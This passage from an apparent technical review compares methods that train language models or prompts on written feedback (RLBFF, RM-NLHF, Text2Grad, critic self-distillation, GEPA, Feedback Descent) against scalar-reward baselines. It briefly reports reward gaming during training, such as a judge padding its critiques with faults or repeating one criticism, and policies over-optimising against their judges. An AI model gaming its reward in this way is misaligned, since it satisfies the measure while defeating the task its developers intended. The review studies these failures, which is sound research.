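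In a small check, human judges compared the full system's answers with single drafts, not with best-of-16. They judged 16 answers better, 7 worse and 21 about the same. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no principles

The comments can also be used to train the reward model itself. In *RLBFF* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues use a four-step process to convert each HelpSteer3 comment into statements about whether a response satisfies a particular principle. For example, a comment that the code works but has no explanatory notes becomes "correctness: yes" and "includes comments: no".

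1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the comment and lists the principles behind it. For each one, it must quote the passage that supports it and say whether the response satisfies the principle fully, partly or not at all.
2. The team discards principles whose quotation does not resemble anything in the comment, which removes about 2 per cent.
3. It also discards partly satisfied principles, because one person's "partly" may differ from another's, and judgements of general helpfulness, because every comment opens with one.
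4. It keeps a principle only if each of the other annotators mentioned something close in meaning, so that "accuracy" can match "correctness".

The last step reduces about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the three annotators' versions of the same point. Three volunteers checked 126 of the conversions, and their majority verdict agreed with DeepSeek's version in 88.9 per cent of cases. The method therefore gains reliability by discarding most of what the raters wrote, including any fault that only one of them noticed.

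The reward model, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, reads a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "yes" or "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of $p$, the reward is

$$\log p - \log(1-p).$$

This is the inverse of the logistic function. At $p = 0.5$ the reward is 0, at 0.9 it is 2.2 and at 0.99 it is 4.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a meaningful zero point, where the model assigns equal probability to the response satisfying the principle and not satisfying it.

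For comparison, RLBFF trained a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size on people's preferences between the same responses to the same prompts. Both models made one pass through their data, each with its own tuned learning rate. The two models are well matched in items, starting model and computation. The paper does not report how long raters spent on preferences and on comments, and this stage involved no policy.

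The team measured how often each model ranked the better of two answers higher. RM-Bench covers conversation, mathematics, programming and safety, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer has the more attractive style. JudgeBench has difficult questions with objectively right answers.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained only on overall helpfulness ratings | 79.9 | 71.4 |
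| Trained on principles, tested with one fixed principle | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on principles, tested with chosen principles | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The headline result, in the last row, is an improvement of 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. However, the researchers told that model which principle to apply to each category of question, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics, and the Bradley–Terry model had no such help. Some of the choices, such as "ethical compliance" for the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, are hard to explain unless the researchers tried several principles and kept the one that scored best.

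When the model had to use "accuracy of information" for everything, its lead fell to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench. JudgeBench has a few hundred pairs, so a 2.0-point lead is a handful of pairs.

The model in the second row was trained only on whether all three annotators had called a response mostly or perfectly helpful, not on the rest of what they wrote, including their reasons. It scored slightly higher than the Bradley–Terry model on both tests, and about the same on JudgeBench as the model with a fixed principle. A good part of the small remaining advantage may therefore come from ratings on which three people agreed rather than from the written reasons. The reasons seem to matter most for RM-Bench and for letting a user specify what to look for.

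The advantage also depends on model size. With an 8-billion-parameter model, even the chosen principles beat the Bradley–Terry model by only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

The clearest benefit is less sensitivity to style. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the better style, the model with chosen principles was right 80.5 per cent of the time and the Bradley–Terry model 64.2 per cent. On the easy pairs, where the right answer has the better style, the Bradley–Terry model did better, with 89.2 per cent against 85.5. It had evidently learned to use style as a clue to correctness. Asking a model specifically about accuracy is a promising remedy for the length bias that Singhal and colleagues found in RLHF.

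### When the judge reasons before scoring

RLBFF also reports a trial that trained policies, but the trial changed two things at once. Both arms started from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and used GRPO. On a newer version of Arena Hard, training raised the score from 44.0 to 55.6 with a judge that used principles, and to 47.5 with the Bradley–Terry model. On WildBench, another set of user requests, the policy trained with the principles judge scored 70.3. The one trained with the Bradley–Terry model scored 67.4, no better than the untrained model's 67.6.

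The first arm used a new judge that wrote out its reasoning before answering "yes" or "no", whereas the Bradley–Terry model gave its score immediately. The trial therefore does not separate the effect of the human comments from that of the reasoning. Training the reasoning judge took 512 hours on an eight-GPU machine, compared with 30 for the Bradley–Terry model. Each judgement took the reasoning judge over 10 seconds and the Bradley–Terry model less than a tenth of a second.

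The benchmarks give a rough idea of how large each effect might be. The team also tested a reasoning judge that had learned from preferences on similar data.

| | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, immediate score | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Preferences, with reasoning | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Principles, immediate score | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Principles, with reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 |

Reasoning alone improved the judge trained on preferences by 4.2 and 6.2 points, nearly as much as principles did. These differences are approximate, because the two reasoning judges started from different models and the judges with principles were again given a suitable principle for each category. Still, a Bradley–Terry model that scores without reasoning first is no longer the strongest way to use comparisons, and a trial that gives a reasoning judge only to the written-feedback side will exaggerate the value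 of written feedback.

Reasoning lowered the score of the model with principles on a third benchmark, which the RLBFF team built to test qualities such as clarity, relevance and avoiding repetition as well as accuracy. The model scored 91.6 when it rated responses immediately and 83.8 when it reasoned first, while the Bradley–Terry model scored 89.5. The team suspects that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because they are trained heavily on mathematics and programming.

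The team trained only one other policy, using principles and an immediate score, and started it from a different model, Llama 3.3. Its score on the newer version of Arena Hard rose from 5.7 to 11.9. This result doesn't settle the question either, because the team ran no Bradley–Terry arm from that model.

### Rewarding a judge for matching human critiques

A fairer test lets both judges reason but gives the human comments to only one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, comes close to this. Its judges read two answers, critique both, and then name the better one. Developers usually train such a judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict matches the human choice.

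A judge can get the verdict right by luck. With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, whereas a model that reasons badly about a mathematics problem rarely reaches the right number. The Alibaba team compared judges' critiques with people's critiques of the same answers, and its summary says that 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts were based on flawed critiques. The share was 26 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter judge. Some flawed critiques were false, and others covered trivial faults but missed the serious one.

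"Flawed" here means unlike the human critique, as measured by another language model, so a judge that found a real fault the humans had overlooked would count as wrong. To check the measure, the researchers labelled 49 critiques themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with their labels 92 per cent of the time when it compared a critique's main points with the human critique, and 73 per cent of the time when it assessed the critique without it. For the cheaper GPT-5-mini, the figures were 86 and 49 per cent. The sample is small, but models evidently find it much easier to check a critique when they have a human one to compare it with.

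The training method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus for a good critique to the ordinary reward for a correct verdict.

- An answer in an invalid format earns $-1$.
- A wrong verdict earns 0, whatever the critique.
- A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critique matches the human one well enough.

The match is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's points that the human also made) with recall (the share of the human's points that the judge made):

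$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The judge gets the bonus if $F_1$ exceeds 0.5. Suppose the human critique contains two main points. If the judge makes three points, including both of these, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 1 and its $F_1$ is 0.8, so it gets the bonus. If only one of its three points matches, its $F_1$ is 0.4 and it gets no bonus.

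Over-optimisation appeared here as well. When the team rewarded recall alone, the judge learned to list as many faults as it could, and its benchmark results fell. When they rewarded $F_1$, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same criticism during long training, which the team fixed by telling the scoring model to check for repetition. Written human feedback does not prevent over-optimisation once a model converts it into a score and a policy trains on that score.

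Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques, all from the preference branch of HelpSteer3. To learn how to handle the rest, the team ran a smaller test on HelpSteer3 alone, using the human critiques for a random half of the pairs and withholding them for the other half. Giving the bonus only on the half with critiques worked worse than ignoring the critiques, which the team attributes to inconsistent rewards. The team then added a second reward model, which learns to predict the bonus from the pairs with human critiques and supplies it for the others. This model has to keep learning as the judge changes, because a fixed version becomes less accurate during training. In the same test, this approach did about as well with critiques on half the pairs as the original method did with critiques on all of them.

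To isolate the effect of the critiques, the team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same pairs without the bonus. Accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, from an average of 63.4 per cent to 61.6. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8, but its seven scores do not average to that.) The critiques thus added 1.8 points, whereas the model trained with the bonus led earlier reasoning judges, built on the same model but trained on different data, by 4 to 6 points. Most of that lead therefore came from something other than human critiques.

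Ordinary reward models, which give an immediate score without writing a critique, also remained competitive. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7 per cent, well above the 7-billion-parameter judge. Among larger models, a 32-billion-parameter RM-NLHF judge did better, with 73.0 per cent against 71.8 for a 70-billion-parameter ordinary reward model. The models differ in their starting points and data, but at the smaller size, neither reasoning nor human critiques made up for the difference.

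The two 7-billion-parameter judges differed more in how well they trained policies than their accuracy suggests. The team used each judge to train a policy with GRPO for 100 steps, on the same prompts and from the same starting model. Four language models then compared the policies' answers to difficult requests. On average, they preferred the policy trained with the critique-based judge 52.3 per cent of the time and the other policy 39.4 per cent of the time. All four favoured the policy trained with the critique-based judge, by margins of about 5 to 23 points. Its answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers does not explain the result.

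This is the best evidence so far that human comments can improve a policy beyond what comparisons alone achieve, because both judges reason and both learned from the same human choices. It does not show that writing comments is a better use of raters' time than making more comparisons. The critique-based judge had everything the other one had, plus the critiques, a model to compare them and about a quarter more training time per step, and the team did not test whether collecting more comparisons instead would have worked better.

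## Trials that set model-written feedback against scalar rewards

Since about 2025, most trials of language feedback have involved no human raters. A stronger language model or a program writes the comments, and the baseline is usually GRPO with a scalar reward. A program supplies the reward for puzzles, mathematics and code, and a language model supplies it for writing. Neither arm uses comparisons between two answers, so a method that outperforms GRPO would not necessarily outperform RLHF.

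Data efficiency here also means saving rollouts rather than human labour, because a checking program produces the scores with almost no computation. A rollout is one attempt at a task, including any tool use and the scoring. Rollouts take computing time, and so does generating the comments, often with a much larger model than the one in training.

### From PPO to GRPO

Earlier trials compared their methods with PPO. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) reported that their method, ALT, matched PPO on Reddit summaries with about 20 per cent of the training samples. The textual feedback was a single word. A reward model trained on the comparisons from Stiennon's project scored 96 summaries of each post, and a program sorted them into five groups labelled from "Excellent" to "Horrible". The policy learned to write a summary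 to match a given label, and at test time it always received "Excellent". The labels were therefore human comparisons in another form. The 20 per cent figure refers to posts. With 96 summaries for each of 19,000 posts, the reward model scored about 1.8 million summaries.

ALT did worse when GPT-3.5 wrote free-form feedback in place of the labels. The trained policy won 33 per cent of the time against PPO and 51 per cent against its own starting model. GPT-3.5 sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary, which later models would probably do less often.

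Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, got better results by attaching each comment to the words it was about.

1. GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and copies out the phrases that the critique praises or faults.
2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to produce the same critiques and phrases, and becomes the reward model.
3. During PPO, every token in a praised phrase earns $+1$, every token in a faulted phrase earns $-1$, and the rest earn 0.

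In one summary, "200 page unpublished novel" was a good phrase and "first time author" a poor one. The table compares the resulting 8-billion-parameter policies with PPO on a single score and with a version of ILF, the method that fine-tunes on refinements.

| | Starting model | PPO | ILF | Text2Grad, marks without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.195 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
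| Programming (average of four tests) | 61.1 | 62.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 22.6 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad beat PPO on all three tasks. The evidence is weakest for summaries, because that result relies on ROUGE, which had agreed poorly with Stiennon's raters. However, GPT-4 also preferred Text2Grad's summaries to PPO's.

The fourth column of scores comes from a version in which GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning or writing a critique. This version did worse than PPO on programming and general requests, so the marks helped there only when GPT-4o had thought about the answer first. The policy received only the $+1$s and $-1$s derived from the critique, never the critique itself, so Song and colleagues object that Text2Grad reduces the text to much the same numbers as ordinary reinforcement learning. The benefit may come from GPT-4o's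 reasoning before it judged. Reasoning first also improved judges trained on plain preferences in the HelpSteer3 experiments.

GRPO has since replaced PPO as the usual scalar-reward baseline. On tasks with checkable answers, a team can run GRPO without collecting preferences, which makes trials much cheaper. But results on these tasks are weak evidence of how the methods compare on the open-ended tasks people developed RLHF for.

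### Learning from a critic's corrections

Song and colleagues wanted to use critiques during training to improve how a policy performs without them. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as the critic. The critic was given the problem and the learner's attempt but no answer key. It wrote up to 200 words of criticism and hints, ending with a verdict on whether the attempt was correct.

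The obvious approach is to train the learner with GRPO on the rewards of two attempts, with a critique in between. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, this learner got 64 per cent of second attempts right but only 35 per cent of first attempts. It had learned to use critiques, but that does little for users who want a correct answer on the first attempt.

Self-distillation trains the first attempt on the results of the second.

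1. The learner attempts a problem, and the critic comments on the attempt.
2. The learner reads the problem, its attempt and the comment, and writes a new solution that does not mention the comment.
3. The reward function scores both attempts.
4. The training program subtracts the average reward of the first attempts from the reward of the second attempt.
5. It then changes the probability of the second attempt as a response to the original problem alone, in proportion to that difference.

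Step 4 subtracts the average reward of the first attempts, whereas ordinary GRPO would subtract the average reward of the second attempts. Suppose the learner succeeds a quarter of the time at first and always succeeds after a critique. Ordinary GRPO would give every second attempt an advantage of $1 - 1 = 0$, so the learner would gain nothing from the critiques. Step 4 gives each second attempt an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Even if only 95 per cent of second attempts succeed, two thirds of all groups of eight contain no failure, and the learner would gain nothing from those groups under ordinary GRPO.

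Step 5 also skips a correction for how the second attempt was produced. The learner had read a critique, so an unbiased update would weight the attempt by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities was 142, a factor of about $10^{62}$. Weights of that size make training impossible, and training was still unstable when they were clipped. Song and colleagues dropped the weights and accepted the bias, much as Scheurer's team had when they derived ILF.

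Feedback modelling instead uses the same critiques as prediction targets. The learner trains to predict the critic's comment from a problem and its own attempt, using the same token-level loss as supervised fine-tuning. Training adds this loss to the two-attempt GRPO objective. The added loss does not train the learner to act on the comment, but predicting what a critic will say about a solution requires learning what is wrong with it.

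The table gives accuracy after training, measured on first attempts made without critique. Knights and Knaves has five characters. In Binary Matrix, the task is to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, and in Shortest Path, it is to find a route through a grid with obstacles. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and DAPO and DeepMath are collections of training problems.

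| | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
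| AIME24, trained on DAPO | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |

On two of the puzzles, both methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy. With 200 test puzzles, each accuracy has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain these gaps. The two-attempt version of GRPO is the better control, because its learner also received critiques. Compared with that version, the new methods added very little on Binary Matrix, where almost all the improvement came from training with two attempts and a critique.

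The gains in mathematics are much smaller. After training on DAPO, the new methods solved about 11 and 20 more of the 500 problems than one-attempt GRPO did. On AIME24, the difference was less than one problem out of 30. The puzzles favour the new methods because a program generated the training and test puzzles from the same template, so advice about one puzzle usually applies to the next.

### How much came from the critic

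To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with a sentence stating only that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. The learner still made a second attempt and trained on it. On Knights and Knaves and MATH500, self-distillation did clearly worse with this sentence than with full critiques. So the advantage does not come simply from trying again, whereas much of ILF's advantage did.

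But the critiques sometimes contained the answer. In a Shortest Path example, the learner had answered that no route existed, and the critic listed the cells of a valid route. In a DeepMath example, the learner had added two numbers wrongly, and the critic supplied the correct sum, which was the final answer. The critique of a Knights and Knaves attempt was more like a teacher's feedback, pointing out circular reasoning and suggesting truth tables. The replacement sentence removed the diagnosis, the advice and the leaked answers together, so the experiment cannot show which of them the learner needed.

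The critic was also nearly thirty times the size of the learner and had no answer key, so its correct judgments came from its own ability. Some of that ability presumably passed to the learner. A natural control would fine-tune the learner on solutions written by the critic, which would cost about as much to produce as critiques. Song and colleagues did not run this control or test a critic of the learner's own size. They argue that copying a stronger model is no use for training the most advanced models, since no stronger model exists. The same objection applies to using a stronger model as the critic, unless people write the critiques instead.

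On MATH500, the untrained learner solved 37.6 per cent of problems at the first attempt and 58.3 per cent after one critique, which gives some idea of how much the critic could add to the learner's own ability. One-attempt GRPO on DAPO raised first-attempt accuracy to 52.6 per cent, still below what the untrained learner reached with a critique. Self-distillation raised it to 54.8 per cent, so training preserved some of the benefit of the critic's help but not all of it.

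The puzzle results suggest the opposite. Before training, accuracy on Shortest Path was 3.4 per cent with or without a critique. The untrained learner apparently couldn't follow even an explicit route, so it had to learn to use the critiques during training. The critiques helped there partly by getting training started. Without them, the learner trained with GRPO settled into answering that no route existed, whatever the grid.

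Song and colleagues also compared self-distillation with fine-tuning only on correct second attempts, a method close to ILF but with a reliable check in place of FeedME's yes-or-no answer. This fine-tuning did worse than self-distillation, which also learns from failed second attempts. A trial that uses ILF to represent language feedback may therefore underestimate how well such feedback works.

### Retraining a judge on an expert's comments

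The methods above need a comment on every failed attempt, which is practical only if a model writes the comments. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) consider tasks that only a few experts with little time can judge. They use a judge that learns from these experts and then does most of the scoring.

1. The policy writes a batch of answers, and the expert writes a detailed assessment of each, ending in a score from 0 to 100.
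2. A judge, built from the same model as the policy, trains to write the same assessments and scores.
3. The policy trains with GRPO on the judge's scores, and stops before over-optimisation does much harm.
4. The expert assesses a batch of the policy's new answers, the judge trains on these assessments, and the policy carries on from where it stopped.

This is online RLHF with a different kind of feedback. In the experiments, though, the expert was also a model. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories written by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote for AI safety experiments.

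Ye and Benton compared each method with a policy trained directly on the expert's scores for every answer it wrote. That training raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They expressed each method's improvement as a share of that gain, so a method that raised story scores by 31 points would recover about 80 per cent of it. This measure is slightly arbitrary, because longer direct training made the policy's answers lose their variety, and the researchers chose by hand when to stop.

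| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no expert comments | 8% | 39% |
| Judge given a rubric based on expert comments | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on expert comments | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The rubric method used about 3,000 assessments for stories, so the yardstick must have used about 150,000. A third of that is 50,000, which would take 2,500 hours at the three minutes Scheurer's raters took to comment on a short summary, and a thousand-word story takes longer to read. At the same rate, the version that recovered 80 per cent with 20 times fewer assessments would take about 375 hours. Its assessments can't be cut indefinitely, because fine-tuning on too few made the judge agree with the expert less than before.

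For Haiku 4.5, the rubric did no better than the judge that had learned nothing from the expert. That judge still needed some expert assessments to show when to stop training, because over-optimisation began within a few hundred steps. Deliberately selecting answers for the expert to assess worked no better than choosing them at random, as Oh and colleagues had found with comparisons.

Fresh comments clearly mattered in a test where the researchers restarted the story-writing policy from the beginning with judges from different rounds of the loop. The policy recovered the whole gap with the judges from the second and third updates, but not with the judge trained only on the starting policy's stories. Wolf and colleagues had found much the same for reward models trained on comparisons, so this part of the benefit does not depend on language.

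### Comments against scores from the same expert

Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert's scores alone. They used their largest story dataset, with which the comment-trained judge had recovered the whole gap. The policy over-optimised against the score-only judge within 200 steps in every round. Updating the judge restored its agreement with the expert on the policy's latest stories, but the agreement soon fell again.

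Of these trials of model-written feedback, this one comes closest to measuring what comments add to the same expert's numerical scores. But the two judges also differed in how they produced a score. The comment-trained judge wrote an assessment first, whereas the score-only judge had an extra output layer that produced a number immediately, like a classic reward model. Reasoning first could explain part of the result. A cleaner control would let both judges write out their reasoning and reward the score-only judge for matching the expert's scores.

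Another pair of judges shows that the expert's scores out of 100 were unnecessary. Each judge read the expert's assessment of a story while writing its own, then trained to write the same assessment without seeing the expert's. One was given assessments with scores and comments, the other only comments, and both recovered about 80 per cent of the gap.

No arm of the trial used comparisons. The baseline was direct expert scoring of every answer, which takes far more expert judgments than RLHF. The tenfold reduction against it is therefore not comparable to the tenfold gain that Asghari and colleagues measured against offline RLHF, which came from better use of comparisons. The expert could have compared pairs of stories on the same schedule, and a judge trained on those comparisons might have needed just as few expert judgments.

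Ye and Benton acknowledge that they ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and that the model they used as the expert is simpler than a human expert. The expert whose comments trained the judge also scored the final answers, so a policy that learned the expert's quirks would get full credit for them.

### Rewriting the prompt

Some methods use comments to improve the model's instructions without changing its parameters. The best known is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

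1. GEPA runs the current prompt on a small batch of training problems. It records the model's reasoning, its use of tools, its scores and any text from the evaluator, such as an error message from a compiler.
2. A language model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same batch, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool.
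4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those in the pool that achieve the best score on at least one validation problem. Prompts that lead on more problems are more likely to be picked.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score.

Step 4 stops the search from using its whole budget to refine one early success. On four of the tasks, always revising the best prompt so far improved on the starting prompts by about half as much as GEPA did.

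The table shows test scores for Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every task.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (requests containing private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
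| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO 48.9. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Counting all rollouts, GEPA used about a sixth as many as GRPO on average, and most of GEPA's were for validation.

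HotpotQA shows why GEPA could beat GRPO so easily. The system searches for documents twice, and the starting prompt for the second search only instructed the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's prompt explained that the second query should look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should name the region. Qwen3-8B could already do this when instructed to. With GRPO, the model had to learn the same strategy by trial and error and store it in its parameters, and its score had risen by only one point after 24,000 rollouts.

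GRPO therefore started with a disadvantage that a competent engineer would have removed. A fairer trial would also run it from the improved prompt, as *Learning, Fast and Slow* does in some of its arms. GRPO barely improved on several of these tasks, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers often run it for hundreds of thousands of rollouts. It gained most on AIME-2025, where better instructions cannot replace mathematical skill, and it beat GEPA there.

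Prompts can be moved from one model to another, an advantage that does not depend on the strength of the baseline. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, by 9 points. An update to Qwen3-8B's parameters could not have been applied to GPT-4.1 Mini.

Counting rollouts fairly is harder when a second model writes the feedback. *P^2O* (2026), which combines GRPO with prompt rewriting, uses six rollouts per problem for the policy and at most two more for improving prompts, and compares the result with GRPO at eight. This cap includes every call to the larger model that writes the reflections. This accounting is more careful than most, but it counts a call to the larger model the same as an attempt by the policy, even if they use different amounts of compute. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which also combines the two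 methods, a training step took about 60 seconds with GRPO alone and about 100 with prompt rewriting, so two arms with the same number of steps can take considerably different amounts of time.

### Comparisons with and without an explanation

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) presents a method for improving any piece of text, such as a prompt, a drawing written as code or a molecule's formula. The method keeps the best version so far and asks a language model for a better one. An evaluator then picks the better of the two and explains the choice. The next request includes all the explanations so far, even those for versions that lost.

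On four of GEPA's tasks, Feedback Descent averaged 62.4, compared with 61.3 for GEPA and 51.1 for GRPO. The GRPO figures come from the GEPA paper, so this is not a second, independent test of reinforcement learning. The four tasks also exclude both sets of mathematics problems, including the one on which GRPO beat GEPA.

Their experiment on molecules is more informative because it tests the comparison without the explanation. The aim was to design molecules that bind to a given protein and resemble usable drugs. Chemistry software scored each design and supplied facts about it, such as its properties and its similarity to known compounds. Each score below is an average over six proteins.

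| Feedback on each new molecule | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, keeping the best of many independent designs | 8.13 |
| Whether it beat the previous one | 8.17 |
| The comparison, with explanations shuffled between pairs | 7.81 |
| The comparison and its own explanation | 9.91 |

Knowing only which molecule had won made almost no difference to the score, while the explanation added 1.74 points. Individual runs vary a good deal. On two of three proteins, Feedback Descent scored higher with half its explanations shuffled than with a quarter shuffled, which only chance can explain. But the gap in the table is larger than those differences, and it is an average over six proteins.

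The model clearly learned far more from explanations than from bare choices, but the experiment favoured explanations. They included facts from chemical databases that no comparison could contain, and the language model read the feedback in its prompt, whereas RLHF trains a reward model on thousands of comparisons. The experiment therefore tests how well a model can use comparisons in its prompt, and gives little evidence of how well a policy can learn from them.

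### Weaker results for prompts in 2026

Two of the 2026 trials included prompt rewriting as a baseline, and it mostly did badly. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a method like GEPA, allowed hundreds to thousands of expert assessments, recovered none of the gap for stories and 25 per cent of it for plans. Song and colleagues tested Feedback Descent on their own tasks. Its prompts barely changed the untrained learner's accuracy on all three puzzles, which stayed at 0.5 to 5.5 per cent. On MATH500, the prompts raised accuracy from 37.6 to about 42 per cent, while one-attempt GRPO reached 53 to 56 per cent.

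The proponents of a rival method ran these baselines, as Agrawal and colleagues had run GRPO. Feedback Descent had no public code, so Song and colleagues wrote their own version. They gave it five rounds of improvement and between 20 and 200 training examples, depending on the task, and report that more examples did not help noticeably. Small budgets can keep such methods from finding any improvement. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), GEPA returned its starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with a limit of 250 calls to the model. With 1,000 calls, this happened in only 5 per cent of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher.

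The type of task probably explains more of the conflict than the budgets do. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) says such results depend on what behaviour a method can produce, how efficiently it searches, and how much information its feedback contains. It also cites a trial by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search competed with GRPO, though GRPO was ahead on some tasks. A prompt can tell a model to do something it can already do, such as searching for the missing document. But an 8-billion-parameter model that cannot keep track of five liars needs training, and no instruction in these trials gave it that skill.

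Creative writing is the exception among Song and colleagues' results. They trained policies on LitBench, a collection of story prompts, where a language model scores each story from 1 to 10. They then tested those policies, without further training, on WritingBench, which covers many other kinds of writing and uses a different model as judge.

| | Untrained | GRPO, one attempt | Feedback Descent | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
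|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.25 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 5.30 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

On LitBench, Feedback Descent nearly doubled the learner's score and beat GRPO by 1.4 points, using only 20 training examples and changing no parameters. The untrained model could evidently write stories the judge liked once the prompt described them. But on WritingBench, Feedback Descent did worse than the untrained model, while the policies with updated parameters all improved. Ye and Benton failed to improve Qwen3-8B's stories by rewriting the prompt, so even the LitBench result does not extend to every model and judge.
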